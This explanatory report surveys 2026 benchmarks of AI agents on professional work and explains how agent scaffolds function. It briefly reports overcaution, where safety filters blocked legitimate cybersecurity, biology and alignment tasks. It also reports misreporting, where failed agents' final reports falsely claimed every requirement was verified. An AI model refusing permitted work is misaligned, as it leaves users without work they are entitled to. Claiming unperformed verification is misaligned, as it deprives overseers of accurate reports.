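The way the experts wrote the tasks also lowered the scores. They could test a draft on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then make it harder. Those three models had pass rates between 18.3% and 18.4%, while the two leading models were not used this way. The 24% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would succeed at a typical request from a colleague.

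Each agent tried every task eight times, which makes it possible to separate tasks an agent does unreliably from tasks it cannot do. Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks on all eight tries, about 23% on some tries, and 63.3% on none. If it had had a 24% chance of passing each task on every try, it would have passed all eight tries on about one task in 90,000. So its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, but it passed only a small share of all the tasks reliably.

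Even a perfect score would leave much of the work in these jobs untested. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on the core activities that the tasks represent. They spent the rest on activities such as meetings, messages, administration and learning. Brand and Burnham also think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that an agent could do the whole job. Every file the agent needs is somewhere in the folder, so it never has to notice that one is missing and ask for it.

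Mercor has since changed the headline measure of *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* from the pass rate to the average share of criteria a model meets, which gives higher numbers. In January, Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.5% by the new measure and 24.0% by the old one, so scores from the newer leaderboard are not comparable with the original pass rates.

### Building a deal from a data room

Investment banking is a good test of whether agents can turn scattered information into finished work. Junior bankers take figures from many sources and build spreadsheets, slides and memos that must be consistent with each other. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former bankers to build a test of this work. Most of the team work at Handshake AI, which provides AI labs with professionals to train and evaluate their models.

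The test has 100 tasks, each based on a job its author had done at a bank. Bankers took an average of five hours per task, and up to 21 hours. The agent gets a data room, the folder of documents bankers share during a deal, and can look up market data, company profiles and filings with the US financial regulator. It must deliver the files a banker would, such as a financial model with working formulas or a slide deck for a client.

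The prompts let the agent choose the method, the assumptions and the comparison companies, but they give somewhat more detail about formats and sources than a junior banker would get, because current models have too little information about banks' conventions.

A leveraged buyout, in which a fund buys a company mostly with borrowed money, shows how the difficulty builds up. The steps below follow Lau and colleagues' description, but the figures are invented.

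Suppose a senior banker wants to know what the fund would earn if it bought a company for ten times last year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) and borrowed $300 million to do so. The agent first has to find the EBITDA. The company's annual report gives $50 million. A presentation by its managers gives an "adjusted" figure of $55 million, which leaves out some costs they consider one-off. The market data service may have a third figure, calculated by its own rules.

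Then the agent has to choose between them:

- With an EBITDA of $50 million, the price is $500 million and the fund puts in $200 million of its own money. If the company is worth $700 million after five years and still owes $200 million, the fund gets $500 million back. That is 2.5 times its money, or 20.1% a year.
- With an EBITDA of $55 million, the price is $550 million and the fund puts in $250 million. It gets the same $500 million back, which is only twice its money, or 14.9% a year.

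The arithmetic is correct in both cases. A fund that wants 20% a year would accept the first deal and reject the second, so the agent needs to work out which definition of EBITDA the parties are using and show the senior banker which one it chose.

The return then has to appear in the workbook, on its summary tab, on several slides and in a memo. Suppose the agent starts with $55 million, realises this is wrong, and corrects the workbook but misses one slide. The client now has a workbook that shows 20.1% and a slide that shows 14.9%, and has good reason to doubt the rest of the package.

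Lau and colleagues graded the results using rubrics with an average of 150 criteria, weighted by importance. An AI agent opened the files, inspected the formulas and marked each criterion. It agreed with human bankers 88.2% of the time, slightly more often than the bankers agreed with each other. The best model, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, failed nearly half of the criteria.

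Bankers also rated agents' outputs without the rubrics and found none good enough to send to a boss unedited. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, 13% needed light edits, 19% moderate edits and 41% major rework, while 27% were unusable.

Lau and colleagues then found the rubric score that best matched a rating of "needs light edits" or better, and counted any output above it as acceptable. GPT-5.4 passed 16% of the tasks by this measure, and 13% on all three attempts. This threshold was stricter than "useful starting points", which is how The Decoder describes the 16%. GPT-5.4 could rarely be trusted with the job, but it was often useful for a first draft, and 69% of the bankers said they would build on the AI's output.

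### Thousands of files

Later benchmarks made the search much harder. Artificial Analysis, the company behind GDPval-AA, released AA-Briefcase in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the benchmark's 91 tasks come from weeks-long projects with thousands of files, including chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met half of the criteria.

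The newest large test is GDPx, which the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay off most. They therefore chose 11 fields for the test, including law, finance, software engineering, chip design and biology, and left out government, insurance and real estate. Fourteen specialist companies supplied the tasks.

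In the finance example described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to search about 2,000 files for the facts. By default it has eight hours. Each model attempts a task three times, and its score is the average. menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* adds that some fields are scored pass or fail and others on a continuous scale, and that all 11 fields count equally towards the total.

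Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on SemiAnalysis' 206-task *GDPx* leaderboard with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that these models ran in their makers' scaffolds (Claude Code, Antigravity and Codex, respectively). Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

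Some of the low scores are due mostly to safety filters rather than a lack of ability. The filters in Opus 5.5 and Astra sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and Astra comes first if those three fields are left out. The filters don't explain the zeros in law and finance.

The tasks were also designed to be hard. Kan and colleagues write about the expertise it takes to make tasks that the leading models solve less than 20% of the time. Models will score low on a benchmark built from such tasks, whatever share of ordinary legal work they can do. The benchmark is also fairly small. If its tasks were spread evenly across fields, each field would have about 19, and an agent that failed all 19 could still have a true success rate of up to about 15% on similar tasks.

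*DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026), a second test of private equity work from the same month, gives a very different impression. Its 21 deal tasks take a professional 27.1 hours on average. GPT-6 Astra, in its native scaffold and highest reasoning setting, met 57.6% of the criteria, although the top four setups were too close to rank. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, as in the example of the two EBITDA figures.

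The data rooms in DeepFinance have 19 files on average, compared with about 2,000 in the GDPx example. The extra files may not explain the gap between 57.6% on DeepFinance and zero on GDPx, because work of similar quality could have produced both scores. DeepFinance gives credit for each criterion, while the near-universal zeros in GDPx's finance tasks suggest that an agent gets nothing there for a partly correct answer.

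### Drawings and professional software

Much office information is not in text. Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis built the Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark to test work with drawings, charts, scans and spreadsheets. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) describes one of MKA's 200 tasks. The agent receives the plans, cross-sections and elevations of a five-storey building. It has to check whether the doors and windows are in the same places on every drawing, then make a presentation that shows each error next to the relevant part of the drawing.

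Experts from 83 occupations helped prepare MKA, and its tasks take a specialist three to eight hours. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met 56.6% of the harder criteria by weight, Gemini 4 Carbon 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%. These differences are too small to show which model is best. Gemini 4 Carbon cost less than a sixth as much per task as Claude Fable 5.2.

Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of work and professional software. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected projects that had taken experts days or weeks and turned them into 1,490 runnable tasks in 55 fields. Only about 150 are public. One task is to rebuild an existing video game in a particular design program. A script then plays the original and the copy with the same inputs and compares their maps, characters and events.

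The team used scripts instead of AI judges wherever a script could do the grading. An agent must get full marks to pass a task, and many tasks give no credit at all unless it meets a particular condition. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would hit something, however accurate the rest of the part would be.

Agents could also control a desktop, and each run could last up to five hours. The public tasks fall into three tiers. The scores below are for the best overall performer, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

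- **Near-Term:** 67 tasks that current agents can at least partly complete. GPT-5.5 passed 38.1%.
- **Full-Spectrum:** 55 tasks, chosen to cover every field. GPT-5.5 passed 22.7%.
- **Last-Exam:** the 38 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 passed none in Codex, and no other agent passed more than one.

Its overall pass rate was 24.0%. The tier counts add up to 160, more than the total of 152 tasks, because some tasks belong to more than one tier.

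The best score on version 1.1 of the benchmark is 45.9%, nearly double the original result, but the newer version may be easier. It has only 122 tasks, the same as the combined size of the two easier tiers, which suggests that it leaves out the hardest tier. The match doesn't prove this, because the tiers overlap, which makes the count less exact. GPT-5.5's original results on the two easier tiers average about 31%, so if the hardest tier is missing, the improvement is about 15 percentage points, not 22.

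### How quickly the scores are rising

These are the best results from each benchmark's first report. The benchmarks measure different things, so the percentages can't be used to rank them by difficulty.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Time a person needs | What the score counts | Best score | Model and scaffold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 1.8 hours (estimate) | Tasks with every criterion met | 24.0% | Gemini 3 Flash, simple tool loop | January 2026 |
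| BankerToolBench | 100 | 5 hours | Tasks needing light edits at most | 16% | GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | Drawn from projects of several weeks | Tasks with every criterion met | 3% | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 152 | Days or weeks | Tasks with full marks | 24.0% | GPT-5.5, Codex | 2026 |
| GDPx | 206 | Agents get 8 hours | Average score over 11 fields | 12.0% | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | November 2026 |
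| DeepFinance | 21 | 27.1 hours | Criteria met | 57.6% | GPT-6 Astra, native scaffold | November 2026 |
| MKA | 200 | 3 to 8 hours | Harder criteria met, by weight | 56.6% | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 |

Scores have risen between model generations, but unevenly. On Agents' Last Exam, with all three models using Claude Code as the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and Fable 5 passed 22.0%. On BankerToolBench, none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs were acceptable, compared with 10% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 on 70% of the tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 was hardly better than Opus 4.5.

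How fast models appear to improve also depends on the scaffold. In Codex, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the pass rate on Agents' Last Exam from 7.2% to 24.0%. In OpenClaw, another scaffold, the same change raised it only from 20.5% to 21.1%. With 152 tasks, the standard error on a score near 20% is more than 3 percentage points, so the OpenClaw increase could easily be chance. Neither model passed any of the hardest tasks in either scaffold.

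None of these office benchmarks has yet shown a rise like that on the Remote Labor Index, where the best score went from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. This is partly because they are new and their creators keep changing the tasks or the headline measure. The first results for APEX-Agents and BankerToolBench are also out of date, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models tested. Current models would very probably do better on both. It is harder to discount the GDPx results as outdated, because they include Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

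### Would a professional pass?

It is hard to say how far these agents are from matching people, because none of the headline scores can be compared with a score for professionals on the same tasks under the same grader. BankerToolBench uses the bankers' own work as a reference for the graders, and Agents' Last Exam uses the experts' finished projects in the same way.

People would not score 100% either. A banker who met each of 150 criteria 99% of the time would meet all of them on only about one task in five. Two bankers marking the same file against the same rubric agreed with each other 84.6% of the time, so some good work would lose marks because of who graded it. The bankers also finalised each rubric after comparing their own version with an AI agent's, which helps to catch the mistakes agents make but may miss those people make.

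Commercial interests are another reason to want a human score. Mercor and Handshake AI make money by helping AI companies improve their models, and Tamindir reports that GDPx's 14 partners sell training data to AI companies. A test that shows a large gap in legal or financial skills is good advertising for such firms. This doesn't make their results wrong, but a human comparison would show whether the tasks are hard for agents in particular or for people too.

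APEX-Agents comes closest to having a human pass rate. Its judge graded the experts' reference answers to all 480 tasks and passed every one. This shows that each task has an answer the judge will accept, but not how a colleague would do without seeing the rubrics, because the experts had already checked their answers against them. The 96 tasks that other experts redid from scratch would be a much fairer comparison. Vidgen and colleagues used them to check the time estimates, and found and fixed minor problems in 10% of the tasks. Grading those experts' answers with the same judge would give a human pass rate to compare with the 24.0%.

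## Why do the benchmarks give such different answers?

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score on both APEX-Agents (30%) and the Remote Labor Index (about 4%). Based on its GDPval-AA rating, Brand and Burnham thought it might also beat the then-record GDPval score of 74%. So depending on the test, the same model could look better than professionals, fail most of its assignments or fail nearly all of them.

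No single difference between these tests explains the scores. Task length alone doesn't, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three but not the highest top score. The need to search for information doesn't fully explain them either. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply only the files the agent needs and compare its work with a professional's, yet their top scores were 70 points apart.

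Some of that 70-point gap comes from differences in the kind of work, since models were weaker at video and 3D design than at text. The scaffolds differed too. Brand and Burnham suspect that the APEX-Agents scaffold held models back. It had 79 tools, and many only wrapped ordinary Python libraries that the models could probably have used better directly.

### Typical work or difficult work

GDPval's tasks come from their writers' own careers, while GDPx and APEX-Agents favour work that is hard for models. A score estimates how much of a job an agent can do when the tasks are typical of that job, but not when experts picked them for their difficulty.

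Suppose a law firm handles 1,000 assignments a year, and an agent always does 900 of them well and always fails the other 100. The agent would score about 90% on a random sample of the firm's work, but zero on a test made up of the 100 failures. If a new model then succeeds at half of those 100, the score rises to about 95% on the random sample and to 50% on the hard test. The hard test therefore exaggerates both how far the agent is from doing the firm's work and how fast it is improving. But it is better for finding out what the agent can't do, because a small random sample would contain few of the failures.

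Luck also makes some tasks look harder than they are. If an agent that passes a task half the time happens to fail when an expert tests it on that task, the task enters the benchmark as a hard one. The agent will still pass that task half the time in the finished benchmark, so it will seem to have improved.

### How much the prompt supplies

Whoever writes a complete prompt has already done part of the job. Suppose a credit memo depends on four facts, and an agent that has all four writes a good memo 90% of the time. If it must find each fact in a crowded folder and gets each one right 85% of the time, it has all four only 52% of the time (0.85^4). The same agent, with the same ability to write the memo, would therefore score 90% on a test with a full prompt but only about 47% on a test with a crowded folder.

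### All-or-nothing grading

If an agent meets each criterion in a rubric 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it meets all n criteria with probability 0.97^n. That is about 54% for 20 criteria and 5% for 100. To meet every criterion in half of its 100-criterion tasks, the agent would have to meet each one 99.3% of the time.

This makes full-pass rates very sensitive to small changes in quality. If an agent improves from 97% to 99% on each of 100 criteria, its full-pass rate rises from 5% to 37%, while its average share of criteria met rises by only two percentage points.

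The same arithmetic shows how an agent can match people on one benchmark and fail most tasks on another. Suppose the bank's human analyst also meets each criterion 97% of the time. Graders who compare the agent's memos with the analyst's, as GDPval's graders do, should prefer each about equally often. But if the bank requires a memo to meet all 100 criteria, the agent and the analyst will both fail about 95% of the time.

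In practice, errors are not independent, because many criteria can depend on the same decision. If 40 of the 100 criteria for the bakery memo depend on one cash flow figure, they pass or fail together. If the agent has a 97% chance of getting that figure right and a 97% chance of meeting each of the other 60 criteria, it passes everything with probability 0.97^61, or about 16%. This is about three times the probability if all errors were independent.

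Tasks also differ in difficulty, so failures cluster on the hard ones. In the January results for APEX-Agents, for example, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average, with about four criteria per task, and passed 24% of the tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed roughly 2%, or 16% even with only two criteria per task.

You therefore can't calculate a full-pass rate from the average share of criteria met. An agent that averages 97% on 100 criteria might miss exactly three in every memo and never pass, or it might write 97 perfect memos and three worthless ones and pass 97% of the time. An employer would want to know which, because every memo from the first agent needs small corrections, while someone has to find the second agent's three bad ones.

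Because failures cluster, a count of failed criteria can also overstate the work needed to fix the output. A banker who corrects one wrong input in a working spreadsheet may resolve dozens of failures at once.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

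METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR sets task lengths and tests models. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of each task. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. METR then chooses a suitable scaffold for a model, runs the resulting agent several times on each task, and checks the results for cheating.

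Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task for a person, the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever β is. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so an error in β matters more. This is one advantage of using the 50% level.

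The horizon shrinks quickly if an employer wants more reliability. In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With these values, the formula gives horizons of 18 minutes at 90% success, 5 minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%.

The last three figures come only from extending the curve, which is least trustworthy there. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted slope too shallow. METR tried other reasonable curves. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

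A model may also pass some tasks at its 50% horizon every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only with the last group.

### The November 2026 results

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's first estimate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete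 Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

If success rates fall as tasks get longer at the same rate as they did for Opus 4.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 2.7 hours at 80% success.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because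 of a few AI research tasks.

### How far software tasks stand for other work

METR measures time horizons mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons there showed similar exponential growth but differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A 27-hour horizon in software is therefore very weak evidence of the length of legal or consulting tasks the same model could finish.

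Even within software, the tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences. Every task is scored automatically, which leaves less room for judgement. No task involves dealing with other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. This is a fair objection for jobs that consist largely of negotiation or judgement. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because finishing long programming tasks is itself knowledge work.

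The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes a human score. It would help to know how many useful evaluations a skilled outsider would have designed.

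AI companies' records of their own work are another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve fits the October figures, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was a little over two hours, compared with up to 27 hours for public models on METR's tasks.

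In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam estimates the horizon on real tasks at 16 minutes in OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes in Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Much of this difference may come from whose hours each source counts. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, and METR compares them to new hires. Naam reports that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes a contractor 20 hours might then take an OpenAI researcher two, so the same agent performance could be counted as 20 hours or as two. A tenfold correction would account for most of the gap at 50% success, but would leave Naam's estimates differing by a factor of three or four.

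Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, which differences in task length can't explain. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If results vary this much within one company's technical work, a single time horizon is a poor guide to office work in general.

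### Low scores without a human score

The office benchmarks have no human score under the same grader, so an agent's low score doesn't show that people would do better. An agent that scores 20% is close to parity if professionals would score 25%, but far behind if they would score 90%.

If a benchmark requires work to meet every criterion, grading errors alone can make even a professional's flawless work fail. Suppose an AI judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a piece of work meets, and its errors are independent. A flawless memo graded on 100 criteria would then pass all of them only 37% of the time. If the judge wrongly rejected 2%, the memo would pass all of them 13% of the time.

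A fair comparison would test ordinary members of the profession as well as its best, and give them enough time and tools similar to the agent's. Human scores are rare, perhaps partly because hiring lawyers or bankers for days of work is expensive.

METR has much better human data, but it calculates task lengths by averaging only the successful times. A "four-hour task" took about four hours for the people who succeeded, while others may have given up or got it wrong. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the recorded times suggested. In a direct comparison by Kinniment and colleagues, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

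Models can also be judged against an employer's own standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is more relevant to a hiring decision than a rubric score with no human comparison, although it covers only one research organisation's work.

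### How the weights decide "most"

Even perfect benchmarks for every kind of task wouldn't settle the claim, because the answer would still depend on whether "most" means most tasks, hours or pay. The table shows an invented month of work in one office.

| Kind of work | Assignments | Hours each | Total hours | Pay per hour | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short enquiries and routine replies | 500 | 0.25 | 125 | $30 | $3,750 |
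| Standard documents with a full brief | 100 | 3 | 300 | $40 | $12,000 |
| Analyses from scattered files | 40 | 10 | 400 | $60 | $24,000 |
| Long projects with a changing brief | 5 | 60 | 300 | $100 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **645** | | **1,125** | | **$69,750** |

Suppose an agent matches the staff on enquiries and standard documents but not on other work. Those tasks account for 93% of the assignments, 38% of the hours and 23% of the pay. If the agent also matches them on analyses that draw on scattered files, the shares rise to 99%, 73% and 57%.

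The agent completes most of the assignments in either case. Whether it does most of the work measured by hours or pay depends entirely on the analyses from scattered files. Agents score far below their GDPval results on that kind of work, and human scores for it are missing.

In real work, the hours a job takes can also be a poor guide to what it pays. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which took a freelancer 29 hours.

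The benchmarks' weights are mostly a matter of convenience. GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. GDPx also counts its fields equally. Multiplying each GDPval occupation's score by its share of the occupations' total earnings would weight the result by pay. METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks, so a group of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This stops one type of task from dominating the result, but the weights don't reflect how often people do that work.

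The survey behind APEX-Agents estimates how bankers, consultants and lawyers divide their working hours among different activities. By its figures, even an agent that matched them on all the core activities in the benchmark would cover slightly less than half of those hours.

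## How does a scaffold turn a model into a working agent?

A working scaffold can be very small. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven scaffolds, nearly all of them built for programming. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code, while the largest have around a million. The designers of each scaffold had to decide how to handle the same seven things: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, context and memory, safety and permissions, helper agents, and ways for users to add features. The small scaffolds leave some of these out. Coding scaffolds also do office work, as they did on GDPx.

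### One credit memo, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex works. Suppose the bank runs a similar agent and gives it the bakery memo.

1. The scaffold builds the context, which is everything the model will read. It combines standing instructions, a description of each tool, the location of the loan folder, the rules on what the agent may change, and the analyst's request. Without this step, the model would have only the request and no sign that the accounts exist.
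2. It calls the model. The output is either a message to the analyst or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in the folder. If nothing carried out that request, the model could only write about bakery chains in general.
3. It runs the tool. It might open last year's spreadsheet inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes do little damage. It may ask a person for permission first.
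4. It adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Otherwise the model would lose the cash flow figure as soon as it had found it. Steps 2 to 4 can repeat hundreds of times.
5. It compresses the history when this gets too long for the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. Otherwise a long email thread could end the job halfway.
6. In some scaffolds, it checks the work. A program can recalculate whether cash flow covers the loan payments, or a second agent can compare the memo with the accounts. Without a separate check, the bank has only the first agent's word that the memo is right.
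7. It stops. In Codex, a turn ends when the model outputs a message with no tool request, which may announce the finished memo or put a question to the analyst. Many scaffolds also limit steps, time or money, because an agent going in circles would otherwise keep spending.

Resending the history takes a lot of computation. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the memo takes 100 steps, the last call contains 200,000 tokens. All the calls together contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million. OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation, but only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. An early version of Codex sometimes listed its tools in a different order, which prevented this reuse.

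### What each part is meant to prevent

A model can do most things on a computer through a command line, but long commands fail easily. A misplaced quotation mark can ruin an edit, and printing a whole file can fill the context with useless text. Scaffolds such as Claude Code, which has 43 tools, reduce these risks with structured tools for narrow actions, like reading part of a file or replacing one passage.

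Small details of a tool can matter a lot. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several scaffolds. One model, Kimi K3, often called the editing tool in the OpenHands scaffold without supplying the text the tool needed. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, and this ended 48 of Kimi's runs. Kimi avoided the error in another scaffold, openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing a new file and editing an existing one.

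Compression prevents the context from overflowing, but a summary can leave out something the agent needs later. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, compression reduced 1,450 messages to three. The summary still recorded where the finished files were, which options the agent had rejected and where to resume. Anthropic has also used context resets, which start a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its context limit, and compression alone didn't fix this. Long-term memory consists of notes that the scaffold keeps from one job to the next, so the bank's agent could read in October what went wrong in March.

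Planning lists are meant to stop an agent from straying from the task or forgetting part of it. The bakery list might include reading the lease, and the scaffold would keep showing the agent that item until the agent ticked it off.

Subagents are helpers that each start with an empty context. One could read the email thread with the bakery's owner and return a half-page summary, so the full thread would not take up space in the main agent's context. The main agent then depends on that summary, and if the summary leaves out the owner's plan to close a shop, the memo will be wrong.

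Stored instructions help when a model can do something properly but often doesn't. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents doing data analysis often tested a statistical model on the same data they had used to fit it. The language model could set data aside for a fair test, but did not do so reliably without a rule. A skill is a package of such rules and procedures. To save space, a scaffold can show the model a short catalogue of skills and load a skill's full text only on request.

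Whether a model can recover from a failure depends on whether the scaffold reports it. Li and colleagues compared two attempts by Kimi K3 to move a text box in an image, each in a different scaffold. Both times, Kimi's command left the image editor waiting for input. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after 300 seconds and Kimi received a timeout message. It realised the command lacked an instruction to quit, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes. PI has no default timeout, so Kimi had no error to respond to and the run sat idle until its 40-minute deadline. Kimi was partly lucky in openJiuwen, because the stuck command had already written the image.

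Checking is harder to get right. Li and colleagues reviewed 45 tasks that Kimi had failed in openJiuwen, and in 35 of them the agent's final report stated that it had verified every requirement. The scaffold's reminder to re-check the requirements didn't decide the outcome in any pair of runs they compared. The agent had no access to the real acceptance test, so it usually wrote its own and reran it. Similarly, a bank's agent could check its memo three times against the wrong year's accounts.

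Anthropic's remedy is a separate judge, much like the critic the Center for AI Safety added for the Remote Labor Index. Early versions of the judge found real faults but approved the work anyway, so it needed several rounds of tuning. In one trial, Anthropic asked for an app for making simple video games. A single agent produced an app whose games didn't respond to the controls. A planner, a builder and a judge together produced an app with a playable game, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

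### Adding one part at a time

Such examples show what a part can do, but not how much it usually adds. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. The version with all the parts is called NanoHarness. The study used ProgramBench, in which an agent studies how a working program behaves and writes its own version from scratch. It covered all 200 programs and two Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each pair of figures in the table gives Qwen's result first.

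| Part added | Change in score (points) | Change in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Structured tools | +4.57 / +3.54 | +16% / +12% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 / +4.46 | +116% / +73% |
| General subagents | Lower for both | +51% / +83% |
| Context compression | −4.86 / −3.85 | −40% / −69% |
| All parts together | +7.37 / +6.21 | +131% / +84% |

Planning lists helped both models slightly, and skills helped DeepSeek more than Qwen. With every part added, Qwen's score rose from 42.88 to 50.25, about two points below its score in Claude Code.

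The general subagents had broad roles such as designing the architecture or repairing defects. The task-specific ones studied the original program's behaviour, compared the copy with it, and reviewed the final submission. Both kinds greatly increased tool use, so extra activity alone doesn't explain the gain. The useful subagents also contained human knowledge of what this test requires. A bank could probably build equally useful subagents for credit memos, but somebody would first have to work out what they should do.

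Hu and colleagues think compression hurt because it removed requirements and details the agent needed later. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps with compression, which may mean they lost track of what remained and stopped too soon. Rebuilding a program depends on an unusual amount of detail, so compression might do less harm when the task is writing a four-page memo.

The parts' separate gains don't sum to the gain from the full set. When tested separately, structured tools and task-specific subagents raised Qwen's score by a combined 10.48 points, more than the full set did. The full set included the two parts that lowered scores on their own, so a version without them might score higher.

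Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, did a similar test with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The basic scaffold scored 69.7% and their improved one 77.0%. They then moved one improved part at a time into the basic scaffold:

- Long-term memory, with 12 lessons from earlier runs, raised the score to 75.3%.
- Better tools raised it to 73.0%.
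- Middleware, code that steps in at fixed points in the loop, raised it to 71.9%. Here it forced a final check when the agent tried to finish.
- The new system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, lowered it to 67.4%.

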